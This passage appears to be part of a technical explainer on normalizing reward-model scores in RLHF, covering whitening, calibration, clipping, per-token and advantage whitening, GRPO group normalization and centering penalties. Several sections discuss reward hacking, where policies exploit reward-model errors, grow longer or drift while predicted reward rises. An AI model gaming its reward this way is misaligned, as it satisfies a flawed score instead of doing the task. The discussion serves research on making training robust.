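Ziegler and colleagues used samples from the starting model to set both the mean and the variance of the reward model's scores. They wanted to keep the scale consistent across training because, in their online experiments, they kept collecting human labels and retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy trained. Each retraining started from a new random final layer, so without normalization it could have shifted the scores by several points and changed their scale. The value model's predictions would then have been wrong, and the same $\beta$ would have had a different effect.

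They always measured the statistics on the starting model's samples, however far the policy had moved. A score of zero therefore always meant the starting model's average, but the scale of the scores was only guaranteed to match across reward models on those samples. Suppose the scores of two successive reward models both have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's text, but on the current policy's text the first has 0.5 and the second has 1. Switching from the first to the second doubles the typical score gap between the current policy's responses, which halves the effective KL coefficient for those responses.

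*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project that Huang and colleagues later reproduced, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but did not rescale them. Human judges preferred a supervised model's summaries to the references 43% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained with reinforcement learning 61% of the time. With an accurate reward model, a policy would therefore typically start a little below zero and finish above it.

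Individual reference summaries can still score far from zero. For a post by someone who had fallen for a friend, Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model gave the human-written summary −1.66, the SFT model's summary −3.42 and the PPO policy's summary 2.87.

OpenAI again centered the scores on human-written text for InstructGPT, its first general instruction-following model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it used a bias to give the answers that hired labelers had written to a wide range of prompts a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning. The project used only 6B reward models, even for the 175B policy. With one reward model, there was no need to keep a consistent scale across models, and dividing the scores would only have meant choosing a different $\beta$.

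The choice of sample also affects the standard deviation. A preference dataset may contain responses of varying quality from dozens of systems, so their scores will usually be more spread out than those of samples from a single SFT model. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 on the preference data and 1.2 on SFT samples, whitening with the preference data makes the effective KL coefficient almost 60% higher than whitening with the SFT samples does, at the same nominal $\beta$.

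### Llama 2 and the inverted sigmoid

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta expressed the reward models' outputs as numbers between 0 and 1, so it applied the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to reverse the sigmoid before whitening the scores. Meta found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward properly against the KL penalty.

Undoing the sigmoid spreads out the scores of good responses. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.99 are 0.04 apart, but their logits are 2.94 and 4.60, a gap of 1.65. The logits of 0.50 and 0.54, which are also 0.04 apart, differ by only 0.16. Training on the outputs directly would have given the policy little incentive to improve a response that already scored 0.95. Meta's version restores that incentive in full, whereas the bounded transforms in later work are designed to weaken it.

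The recipe used two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It took the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Whitening came after this choice, so it applied one mean and one standard deviation to a mixture of two scales. An offset between the two models doesn't affect how responses to a tagged prompt compare, because they all get safety scores. On other prompts it can, because a response scored for safety may be compared with one scored for helpfulness. For example, a response with a safety score just below 0.15 has a logit of about −1.7, so it would beat a safe but unhelpful response with a helpfulness logit of −3. Whitening can't correct this ranking because it preserves order.

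Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Ziegler and colleagues had used 0.03 for Reddit summaries, also on scores with unit variance, so Llama 2's penalty per nat was three to six times weaker. The comparison is loose, partly because chat responses are usually longer than summaries, so divergence can build up over more tokens. The Llama 2 paper's definition of the reward also doesn't specify which responses Meta used to compute the mean and standard deviation, or whether it froze these values or recomputed them for each batch.

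### Choosing the unit by calibration

A standard deviation of 1 is a convenient unit, but it has no connection to preference probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses an alternative. It replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices. The training data always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, even when the gap was tiny, so the proxies' scores were miscalibrated.

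To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that gave the best predictions on a validation set labelled with the gold model's probabilities. Suppose a response that scores one point higher than another should win 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model assigns 65% to a gap of 0.62, so if the other gaps are off by the same factor, the best constant is 0.62. A one-point gap in the rescaled scores then corresponds to a 73% preference again. The researchers also shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's responses averaged zero.

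Unlike whitening, calibration lets a reward model keep its larger spread of scores when its greater confidence is justified, so its scores influence the policy more strongly at a fixed $\beta$.

The study rescaled the scores only after the experiments, to make the results comparable. Its authors expected that rescaling them beforehand would probably not have changed reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimizer largely ignores the overall scale of the loss. That reasoning applies when the whole loss changes by the same factor, but if the loss also contains a KL penalty, rescaling only the score changes the balance between the score and the penalty.

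| Recipe | Responses that define zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Samples from the starting model | Standard deviation of 1 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Human-written reference summaries | Unchanged |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers' demonstrations | Unchanged |
| *Llama 2* | Not specified | Standard deviation of 1, after the logit |
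| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Samples from the initial policy | Calibrated for the proxy models |

### Prompt offsets inflate the standard deviation

The standard deviation of a pooled sample has two sources. Scores differ between responses to the same prompt, and they also differ between prompts because of the arbitrary offset $C(x)$. If the offsets are unrelated to the differences within prompts, the variances add:

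$$s^2=s_{\text{within}}^2+s_{\text{offset}}^2.$$

The optimal policy depends only on score differences within each prompt, but whitening divides by the total standard deviation, which also includes variation in the offsets between prompts. Suppose two reward models agree on every comparison and have a within-prompt standard deviation of 1. The offsets are constant in the first model and have a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. Whitening divides the first model's scores by 1 and the second's by 1.8, so the effective KL coefficient is 80% higher with the second model. Comparisons within prompts can't determine the offsets, so this difference depends on incidental details of training.

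A developer can avoid the problem by generating two responses to each prompt. The offset cancels in the difference between their scores, and the average of $\tfrac12(r_1-r_2)^2$ estimates $s_{\text{within}}^2$. Dividing by $s_{\text{within}}$ gives both reward models in the example the same effective coefficient.

### When a reward model scores parts of a response

One mean and one standard deviation are enough when each response receives one score, but they were not enough for the reward model in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That model scores each short segment of a response, so that PPO gets feedback throughout the text instead of only at the end. A new segment begins wherever the SFT model is especially uncertain about the next token.

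When scores are assigned to segments, even a constant shift can change the optimal policy. Yin and colleagues trained their reward model by averaging the segment scores in each response and applying the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the averages. Adding 1 to every segment score raises both averages by 1 and leaves their difference unchanged, so, as before, the comparisons don't determine the zero point. PPO, however, maximizes the sum of the segment rewards. The same shift adds 30 points to a response with 30 segments but only 10 to a response with 10, which favors longer responses.

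Yin and colleagues compared four ways of normalizing the segment scores on Phi-3-mini Instruct, a 3.8B model. Stronger language models judge the answers on all three benchmarks. The first two rows show the model before training and after PPO with an ordinary reward model that gives one score per response.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
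|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| One score per response | 27.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Segments, no normalization | 19.6% | 2,446 | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| Segments, mean and deviation of all segments | 17.3% | 2,420 | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Segments, mean and deviation of last segments | 20.3% | 2,551 | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Segments, position-dependent | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |

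When segment scores were normalized with a single mean and standard deviation, training on them barely raised the length-controlled win rate and gave a lower rate than training on one score per response. Compared with no normalization, this normalization scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard and lower on the other two benchmarks. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each of its win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 1.4-point lead there is weak evidence of a real difference.

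Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to how scores vary with position. Responses often open with a greeting or similar phrase that does little to answer the prompt, and these segments tend to score low. Subtracting the global mean makes their rewards strongly negative, so training discourages the policy from writing them and produces what the paper calls an "impolite LM".

Their solution makes the mean and standard deviation depend on position. If a segment is number $t$ of $T$, its position is $p=t/T$, and the normalizers are

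$$\mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma.$$

They sampled 60,000 items from a preference dataset, scored every segment, and fitted the four coefficients with a regression method that resists outliers. The coefficients stay fixed during policy training. PPO generates a complete response before scoring it, so $T$ is known. The logarithm is zero at the end of a response, where $p=1$, and the formulas reduce to the constants $b_\mu$ and $b_\sigma$.

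Suppose $w_\mu=0.5$, $b_\mu=1$, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and responses have ten segments. A typical first segment then scores −0.15, a typical last segment scores 1, and the average over all positions is 0.60. Subtracting this global mean gives the typical first segment a reward of −0.75 and the typical last segment a reward of 0.40. Subtracting the position-dependent mean instead gives both a reward of 0, so a segment gets a positive reward only if it scores higher than is typical for its position.

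The gain of more than 11 points in length-controlled win rate over no normalization is too large to be sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The lead over global statistics on Arena-Hard is only 2.7 points. Part of the gain may come from a change in the KL penalty's relative strength, since the four methods divide the scores by different amounts and the study kept $\beta$ at its default of 0.01. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence would have separated this effect from that of the normalization itself.

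### What open-source code and recent recipes do

Fixed statistics were still common in 2025. Yin and colleagues write that most open-source PPO implementations for whole-response rewards, including the OpenRLHF library that their own code builds on, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation from a calibration dataset. This dataset can be the preference data that trained the reward model, which avoids generating new responses. A normalized score of zero then corresponds to the average score of the chosen and rejected responses in that data. The code normalizes the score before subtracting the KL penalty, so the standard deviation affects the strength of the penalty relative to the reward for a given $\beta$.

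The TRL library can also center scores while training the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its `center_rewards_coefficient` setting, which adds a penalty for nonzero mean rewards to the reward model's loss. The penalty is applied before policy training begins, so it cannot adjust to changes in the policy's average score on a prompt, although the guide presents it as an implementation of subtracting that average.

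Other recent recipes use statistics from the current batch. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains models on questions from many fields, each with a reference answer. It subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides by the batch standard deviation, so above-average responses get a positive reward.

Outside language models, *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses fixed statistics for robots that learn to handle objects. It estimates a mean and standard deviation for each task from data available before policy training. Normalizing rewards with these values puts different reward models on comparable scales, preserves the order of the rewards over time, and keeps the reward for a given movement the same throughout training.

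### What frozen statistics leave unchanged

Subtracting one constant doesn't remove score differences between prompts. Suppose cooking prompts average 6, prompts in French average 0, and the whole dataset averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3. After whitening, the averages are 1 and −1. A typical French response still scores lower than a typical cooking response, even if both are equally good. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts were for brainstorming and open-ended writing, and others were for classification and question answering, so a single shift covered very different tasks.

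Removing these offsets requires a separate baseline for each prompt. *RLPR* (2025) uses one for a different kind of reward, the probability a model assigns to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Some answers are easy to guess without reasoning, so the method subtracts the probability the model assigns to the answer when it skips the reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.70 on one question and from 0.05 to 0.30 on another, the raw rewards are 0.70 and 0.30, but the adjusted rewards are 0.10 and 0.25. The method then clips negative values to zero, so reasoning that makes the answer less likely gets the same reward as reasoning that makes no difference. According to the paper, the adjustment makes training more stable.

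Frozen statistics also go out of date, because they describe the original sample of responses and the policy's scores rise as it trains. In the normal-distribution example above, the optimal policy at 8 nats scores 4 standard deviations higher than the SFT model, so its whitened scores average 4 instead of 0. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the average, and using constant statistics keeps the effective KL coefficient fixed. But a penalty of −1 for an unfinished response starts one standard deviation below the average and ends up five below it. The scores would also fall on a different part of the curve of any nonlinear transform applied after whitening.

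Whitening with fixed statistics does not protect against reward hacking either. It preserves both the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. If a hacked response outscores an honest one by three times as much as the honest one outscores a poor one, it still does after whitening. The optimal policy therefore produces the same share of hacked responses with raw and whitened scores when the effective KL coefficient is the same.

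*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tests how far a policy can safely optimize such a reward. The researchers trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model with a range of KL coefficients, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

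Besides applying a KL penalty, Meta took two precautions against reward hacking in Llama 2. It used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, and it checked the results with a second reward model trained on a wider range of public data. Meta saw no divergence between its own reward and human preferences, and suggested that regularly updating the models may have helped prevent it.

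## What changes when rewards are normalized during training?

Frozen statistics describe the policy as it was before training began. Many training programs instead compute a mean and standard deviation from the responses that the policy produces as it learns. Papers and code use "normalization" and "whitening" for several methods of doing this. These methods differ in which number they rescale and whether it already includes the KL penalty.

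| Operation | What it rescales | Source of the statistics | Before or after the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score normalization | The score of each response | Scores seen so far in training | Before |
| Per-token reward whitening | The reward at each token | The current batch or minibatch | After |
| Advantage whitening | The advantage at each token | The current batch or minibatch | After |
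| GRPO group normalization | The score of each response | The group of responses to one prompt | Before, if the KL term is in the loss |

Hugging Face's *ppo trainer*, the source code of an older PPO trainer from the TRL library, can apply all of these except GRPO's in a single update:

1. It adds the new scores to a running mean and standard deviation, then divides them by the running standard deviation. A separate setting also subtracts the running mean.
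2. It clips the scores to a fixed range, if the developer has chosen one.
3. It gives every token a KL penalty and adds the score to the last token's reward.
4. It whitens the per-token rewards, if the developer has switched this on.
5. It computes the advantages and whitens them.

Dividing in step 1 changes how strongly a given $\beta$ constrains the policy, whereas dividing in steps 4 and 5 rescales the score and the penalty together, so their relative weight stays the same.

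### Running statistics move the KL coefficient

Let $m_t$ and $s_t$ be the mean and standard deviation at training step $t$. The policy trains on $(r-m_t)/s_t$, and the argument for fixed whitening applies at each step:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(t)=\beta\,s_t.$$

The effective KL coefficient changes during training even if the developer keeps $\beta$ fixed. Whether it rises or falls depends partly on how much of the training history the normalization statistics cover.

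Suppose the scores in each batch have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy's average score climbs steadily from 0 to 4. If $s_t$ is the standard deviation of all scores so far, the climb adds $4^2/12\approx1.33$ to the variance by the end, so $s_t=\sqrt{1+1.33}\approx1.53$. With $\beta=0.05$, the effective coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.076. The penalty becomes about 50% stronger, even though the spread of scores within a batch hasn't changed.

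Normalizing with statistics from the current batch alone keeps the rise in average score during training from affecting the scale, but a loss of variety still changes it. If the policy settles into one style and the spread of its scores halves, the effective KL coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.025, so the penalty weakens as the policy becomes less diverse. Batch statistics are also noisy. With 128 normally distributed scores, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 6%, and the coefficient fluctuates by as much from one update to the next.

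The moving mean doesn't affect the optimal policy at any given step, but the same response gets a different reward early and late in training, so the value model has to keep relearning its predictions. The moving mean also changes how severely a fixed score of −1 penalizes unfinished responses. *PPO Trainer*, in Hugging Face's current TRL documentation, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from an unfinished response's score instead of replacing the score. The penalty then no longer depends on where zero falls, though it still depends on the scale of the scores.

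### Clipping rewards in PPO

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) compared several of these operations on a 7B Chinese dialogue model. With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but humans and GPT-4 did not judge the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses grew longer and more predictable, and it drifted far from the SFT model.

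The first method tested was reward scaling, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum without centering them. Training followed the same course with and without it. This is unsurprising for a run with no KL penalty, because whitening the advantages later removes most of the effect of multiplying rewards by a common factor.

They then normalized the scores and clipped the result:

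$$\tilde r=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-m}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

One of their settings was $\delta=0.3$, a severe limit. If scores are normally distributed, 76% of them are more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so for about three in four responses the reward depends only on whether the score was above or below average. Two responses beyond the same limit get the same reward, however far apart their raw scores are.

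Clipping made training more stable than plain PPO. The choice of $\delta$ made little difference early on, but in the second half of training, runs with looser limits changed the policy more and reached higher rewards. Zheng and colleagues warn that these higher rewards did not mean better responses in human evaluation. Even at $\delta=0.3$, the reward, the KL divergence and the other measures kept rising together, which they took as a sign that the policy would eventually collapse too.

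If rewards are normalized with running statistics and then clipped, the ceiling on raw scores changes as those statistics change. The ceiling is $m+\delta s$, where $m$ is the running mean, $s$ is the running standard deviation and $\delta$ is the clipping threshold. With a mean of 4.78, a standard deviation of 1.91 and $\delta = 0.3$, it is 5.35. If the policy's average score later rises to 7 and the spread stays the same, the ceiling rises to 7.57. A policy that exploits the reward model can therefore keep gaining reward by raising its raw scores.

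Adding a KL penalty limits the drift. The clipped reward always lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so by the bound on bounded rewards, the optimal policy's divergence cannot exceed $2\delta/\beta$, whatever the running mean. With $\delta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.05$, that limit is 12 nats. Without a penalty there is no such bound. Zheng and colleagues compared ways of constraining the policy and found, consistent with this, that only a KL penalty or a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of tokens) kept training stable for long. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05, whereas an earlier Anthropic project had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect.

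"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" proposes a final recipe, PPO-max, that normalizes and clips reward scores using their historical mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human annotators preferred PPO-max's responses 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. The recipe also pretrains the value model, clips gradients and mixes in ordinary language-model training, so this result can't be attributed to the normalization.

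### Whitening the reward at every token

Per-token whitening acts on rewards that already contain the penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code did this in every minibatch, and the earlier reproduction by Huang and colleagues prints the function. It subtracts the mean $m$ of all the token rewards and divides by their standard deviation $s$. With the setting `shift_mean=False`, which OpenAI used for rewards, it then adds the mean back. (The accompanying text attributes this to the opposite setting, but the code is unambiguous.) Each token's reward becomes

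$$\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m=\frac{r_t}{s}+m\left(1-\frac1s\right).$$

The first term on the right divides both the score and the KL penalty by the same factor. The second adds the same constant to every token's reward.

In their later summarization study, Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 chose them over the human-written references less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well. GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer summaries in this study, so the shorter length could account for the lower win rate. TRL's current PPO trainer, which builds on this study, leaves reward whitening off by default.

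Huang and colleagues do not explain why whitening shortened the summaries. The added constant is one possible cause, inferred from the arithmetic of the code, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

Take a response of 50 tokens with a score of 4 on the last token, and ignore the KL penalty for the moment. The mean reward per token is $4/50=0.08$. The variance is $16/50-0.08^2=0.3136$, so the standard deviation is 0.56. The constant is

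$$0.08\left(1-\frac{1}{0.56}\right)\approx-0.063.$$

Normalization raises the score itself from 4 to 7.14, but the constant subtracted at each of the 50 tokens removes 3.14 in total, so the response still receives 4. The mean and standard deviation can stay at 0.08 and 0.56 for a second example, because real batches contain hundreds of responses (512 in this study) and one response hardly changes them. A 25-token response that also scores 4 has the constant subtracted only 25 times and receives 5.57, about 1.6 more than the longer one. That difference equals 0.88 raw points, so a 25-token summary scoring 3.12 would receive the same total as a 50-token summary scoring 4.

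The KL penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If a divergence of 20 nats is spread evenly over the 50 tokens at $\beta=0.05$, the penalty subtracts 0.02 from each token's reward. The mean falls to 0.06, the standard deviation stays at 0.56, and the shorter response's gain falls to about 1.2.

Whether the constant favors longer or shorter summaries depends on the sign of the average reward. The 6.9B reward model gave one SFT summary a score of −3.42, which over 50 tokens would produce a constant of about +0.07 per token and so reward length. A policy whose average score starts below zero and ends above it could therefore be pushed toward longer summaries at first and shorter ones later.

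Removing the mean completely would make the problem worse. In the first example, each token would then receive an extra $-0.08/0.56\approx-0.14$, and the 25-token response would gain 3.6. Dividing by $s$ without subtracting anything avoids the problem because it adds no constant.

The calculation also assumes that the constant is not added after a response ends. Programs usually pad short responses with filler tokens so that all rows of a batch have the same length. In the older TRL source, Hugging Face passes a mask to the whitening function to exclude filler from the mean and standard deviation. But the code sets the rewards on filler positions to zero before whitening, not afterwards. If those positions keep the constant, part of it is added to the advantage of the last real token. With 25 filler positions and PPO's common settings ($\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.95$), this would cancel roughly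 half of the shorter response's gain. The function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask, so the size of the effect in their runs depends on how the surrounding code handled padding.

In OpenAI's original experiments, the constant could not have favored short responses because the program always sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the tasks about writing style), even after an end marker. Every response therefore received the same total from the constant. This side effect can occur only when someone reuses the function for responses of different lengths.

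### Whitening advantages

PPO programs commonly whiten the advantages as a last step, subtracting the mean without adding it back. verl, another open-source library for reinforcement learning, whitens them after computing the value model's training targets, so the targets keep their original unit. It also masks out tokens that the policy did not write.

Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't favor short responses, unlike subtracting one from every reward. A token's reward counts toward the returns of all the tokens before it, so a constant penalty per token adds up over the length of a response. An advantage multiplies only the gradient of its own token's log-probability, which averages to zero, so the constant has no systematic effect.

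Dividing advantages by their standard deviation multiplies the whole policy update by one number, so it can't correct a badly chosen penalty coefficient $\beta$. Suppose the score contributes 2 to a token's advantage and the penalty contributes −0.5. If another reward model gives scores twice as large, the contributions are 4 and −0.5. Whitening divides both by the same number, so the penalty still has half its former weight relative to the score.

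Whitening the advantages also cancels most of the effect of per-token reward whitening. Once the value model has adjusted to the new scale, dividing all rewards by 0.56 also divides the advantages by 0.56, and whitening the advantages removes that factor. The constant added to the rewards remains, and the value model must still adjust to a scale that changes from batch to batch. Zheng and colleagues found that strictly clipping the advantages had much the same effect as clipping the rewards but was harder to tune, and they recommend constraining the rewards.

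### What GRPO's normalization cancels

For a group of $K$ responses to one prompt, GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* sets out:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the response's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The score can come from a learned reward model. According to the source code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, TRL's GRPO trainer accepts a pretrained model as its reward function.

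Replace every score with $aR_i+b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(aR_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}=A_i.$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ may differ between prompts, so GRPO's normalization removes the arbitrary offset $C(x)$ as well as the scale of the scores. Whitening the scores before passing them to GRPO therefore only changes their size relative to any fixed penalty or second reward.

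A nonlinear transform usually does have an effect. Suppose a transform $f$ leaves all the advantages in a group unchanged, and call the new mean and standard deviation $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$. Then

$$f(R_i)=\mu_f+\sigma_fA_i=\mu_f+\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma}(R_i-\mu),$$

so the transformed scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the originals. With three or more distinct scores, a curve will generally fail this condition. Scores of 1, 2 and 6, for example, give advantages of −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If each point above 3 counts as only a quarter of a point, the 6 becomes 3.75 and the advantages become −1.10, −0.22 and 1.32. The worst response now gets a stronger push downward and the middle one a weaker push.

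Groups of two are an exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalizing two scores keeps only the sign of their difference. A log-sigmoid or any other increasing transform would therefore make no difference to such a run, and a gap of 0.01 would count as much as a gap of 5.

### A different KL coefficient for each prompt

Suppose the KL term is in the loss, outside the advantage. If the group is large and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of scores for prompt $x$, then one update pushes the policy to increase

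$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{s(x)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{s(x)}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,s(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\Bigr).$$

If a program divides the scores for prompt $x$ by $s(x)$ and then applies the KL penalty, the effective KL coefficient is $\beta\,s(x)$, which differs between prompts. If it subtracts the penalty from each score before normalizing the group, the division scales both the score and the penalty, so the coefficient remains $\beta$.

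Suppose $\beta=0.05$, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. The effective coefficients are then 0.1 and 0.01, so a gap of 0.1 points on the second prompt moves the policy as much as a gap of 1 point on the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time with the 0.1-point gap and 73% of the time with the 1-point gap.

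As with right-or-wrong rewards, the division therefore pushes the policy to change just as strongly when the reward model's scores for different responses are nearly equal as when they are far apart.

GRPO recipes often use a much smaller $\beta$. One example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for training a reasoning model, sets it to 0.001, with 16 responses per prompt. With $\beta$ this small, the division affects the update mainly through the factor $1/s(x)$ outside the brackets, which gives more weight to prompts whose scores are close together. This weight is also uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from 16 normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 18%.

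Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the advantage a single response can gain from reward hacking. No advantage in a group of $K$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is about 3.9 for 16 responses. If the reward model mistakenly scores one response 100 and the other 15 about 0, the first gets an advantage of 3.9 and the others get about −0.26. But the error also shrinks the differences among the other responses. The standard deviation is about 24, so a 2-point gap between two of them becomes 0.08.

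### Should GRPO divide by the deviation at all?

A variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also changes how the loss averages over tokens, because the original method penalized each token less in longer wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues against dividing because, with right-or-wrong rewards, it magnifies differences on prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

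*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the probability $p$ that the policy answers a prompt correctly, while GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of that function is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.99$, so GRPO gives an extra percentage point about five times as much weight at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. Prompts at $p=0.5$ still produce the largest expected updates. These are about 25 times as large as those at $p=0.99$ without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and about 5 times as large with it.

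When the reward is learned, a small standard deviation suggests that the responses are about equally good, in which case much of the difference between their scores may be error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models the score as a true value plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. If $\tau^2=0.25$, the true values account for 80% of the variance in scores on a prompt where their own variance is 1, but only 14% on a prompt where it is 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups of scores the same spread, so on the second prompt it mostly amplifies noise.

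The same study tested this with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, providing the most direct evidence on learned rewards in the debate. Removing the division improved the diversity of responses and their quality, as measured by win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. If $\beta$ is above zero, however, removing the division also changes the effective KL coefficient, so showing how much of the gain comes from handling noise better would require a comparison at equal KL divergence.

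Dividing also discards information about how much higher the reward model scores one response than another. Suppose adding a joke raises the score by 0.4 on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 1.6 on the other 20%, and the policy can't tell which prompts are which. On average, the joke doesn't change the score. But if the joke is the main difference within each group, the division gives every prompt equal weight, and the policy learns to add jokes because they raise the score on 80% of prompts.

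*AlphaBet* (2026) documents a distortion of this kind in forecasting, where the reward comes from a formula rather than a learned model. The researchers trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to predict events, using scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true probability. Under one such rule, the Brier score, raising a forecast slightly above 80% for an event with an 80% chance brings a small gain if the event happens and a loss four times as large if it does not, so the two balance on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the gain and loss equal in size, so the model learns to forecast closer to 100%. In the experiments, standardization steadily worsened the probabilities and made them too extreme, while the model picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before.

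Some evidence also favors dividing. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for using the required format. Without the division, the models produced the correct format 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, compared with 76% for standard GRPO. Average accuracy was similar, at 29.3% without the division and 30.2% with it. Because this setup adds two rule-based rewards together, which creates its own scaling problems, it is weak evidence about a single learned score. But it shows that removing the division can destabilize a training recipe tuned with it.

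*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. It predicts that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can shift the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. In trained 9B models, the balance was within 0.01 of the predicted values for groups of four and eight. The shift rises and falls irregularly as the group size $K$ changes, so a developer who changes $K$ to save computing time may also change what the policy learns.

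Without division by the group's standard deviation, the scale of the reward matters again. Subtracting the group mean still removes the offset $C(x)$, but doubling the spread of the scores doubles the reward term relative to the same KL penalty. A developer can restore a common scale by dividing every group by the same number, such as a frozen standard deviation of differences within prompts. This keeps $\beta$ comparable between reward models, and prompts with nearly tied responses still have little influence on the update.

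## Can a reward model be trained to give centered scores?

Comparisons between responses don't determine where zero falls on each prompt, so a developer can set it during reward-model training by adding a term to the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this to combine the scores of several reward models. They trained 25 models for each task and size, differing only in random seed, and grouped them into ensembles of five. An ensemble can catch errors that only some of its members make, for instance by using the lowest or the median score as the reward.

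Taking the minimum score across several reward models fails if each model has its own offset. Suppose model 1 scores two responses 1 and −1, and model 2 scores them −1 and 1. The minimum is −1 for both responses, which is reasonable when the models disagree. Now add 10 to all of model 2's scores on that prompt, which changes none of its predicted preferences. Its scores become 9 and 11, so the minimum always comes from model 1 and model 2 has no influence.

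To give the models a common zero, Eisenstein and colleagues penalized the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\eta\,(r_c+r_r)^2.$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The paper adds the penalty to an objective that training maximizes, which must be a sign error. It sets $\eta=0.01$ for both dialogue and summarization.

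Averaging the ensemble members' scores doesn't require a common zero, because their offsets average to a single offset per prompt, which cancels as usual. The average was also the best combination in one of the paper's main tests, which picked the best of 64 summaries and scored it with a larger reward model. With the 3B reward models, the average reached 0.83, the median 0.76 and the minimum 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a single model. These results support using ensembles but don't isolate the effect of centering.

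TRL's `center_rewards_coefficient` setting applies this penalty. Hugging Face leaves it off by default, and the documentation's example sets the coefficient to 0.01. Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a copy of that documentation, lists 0.01 as the recommended value and adds that mean-zero rewards help with reward hacking. Shifting all scores equally doesn't change how far a hacked response scores above the others, so any benefit has to come from the penalty's side effects on the gaps between scores, or from a later step that depends on where zero lies.

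### Midpoints and gaps

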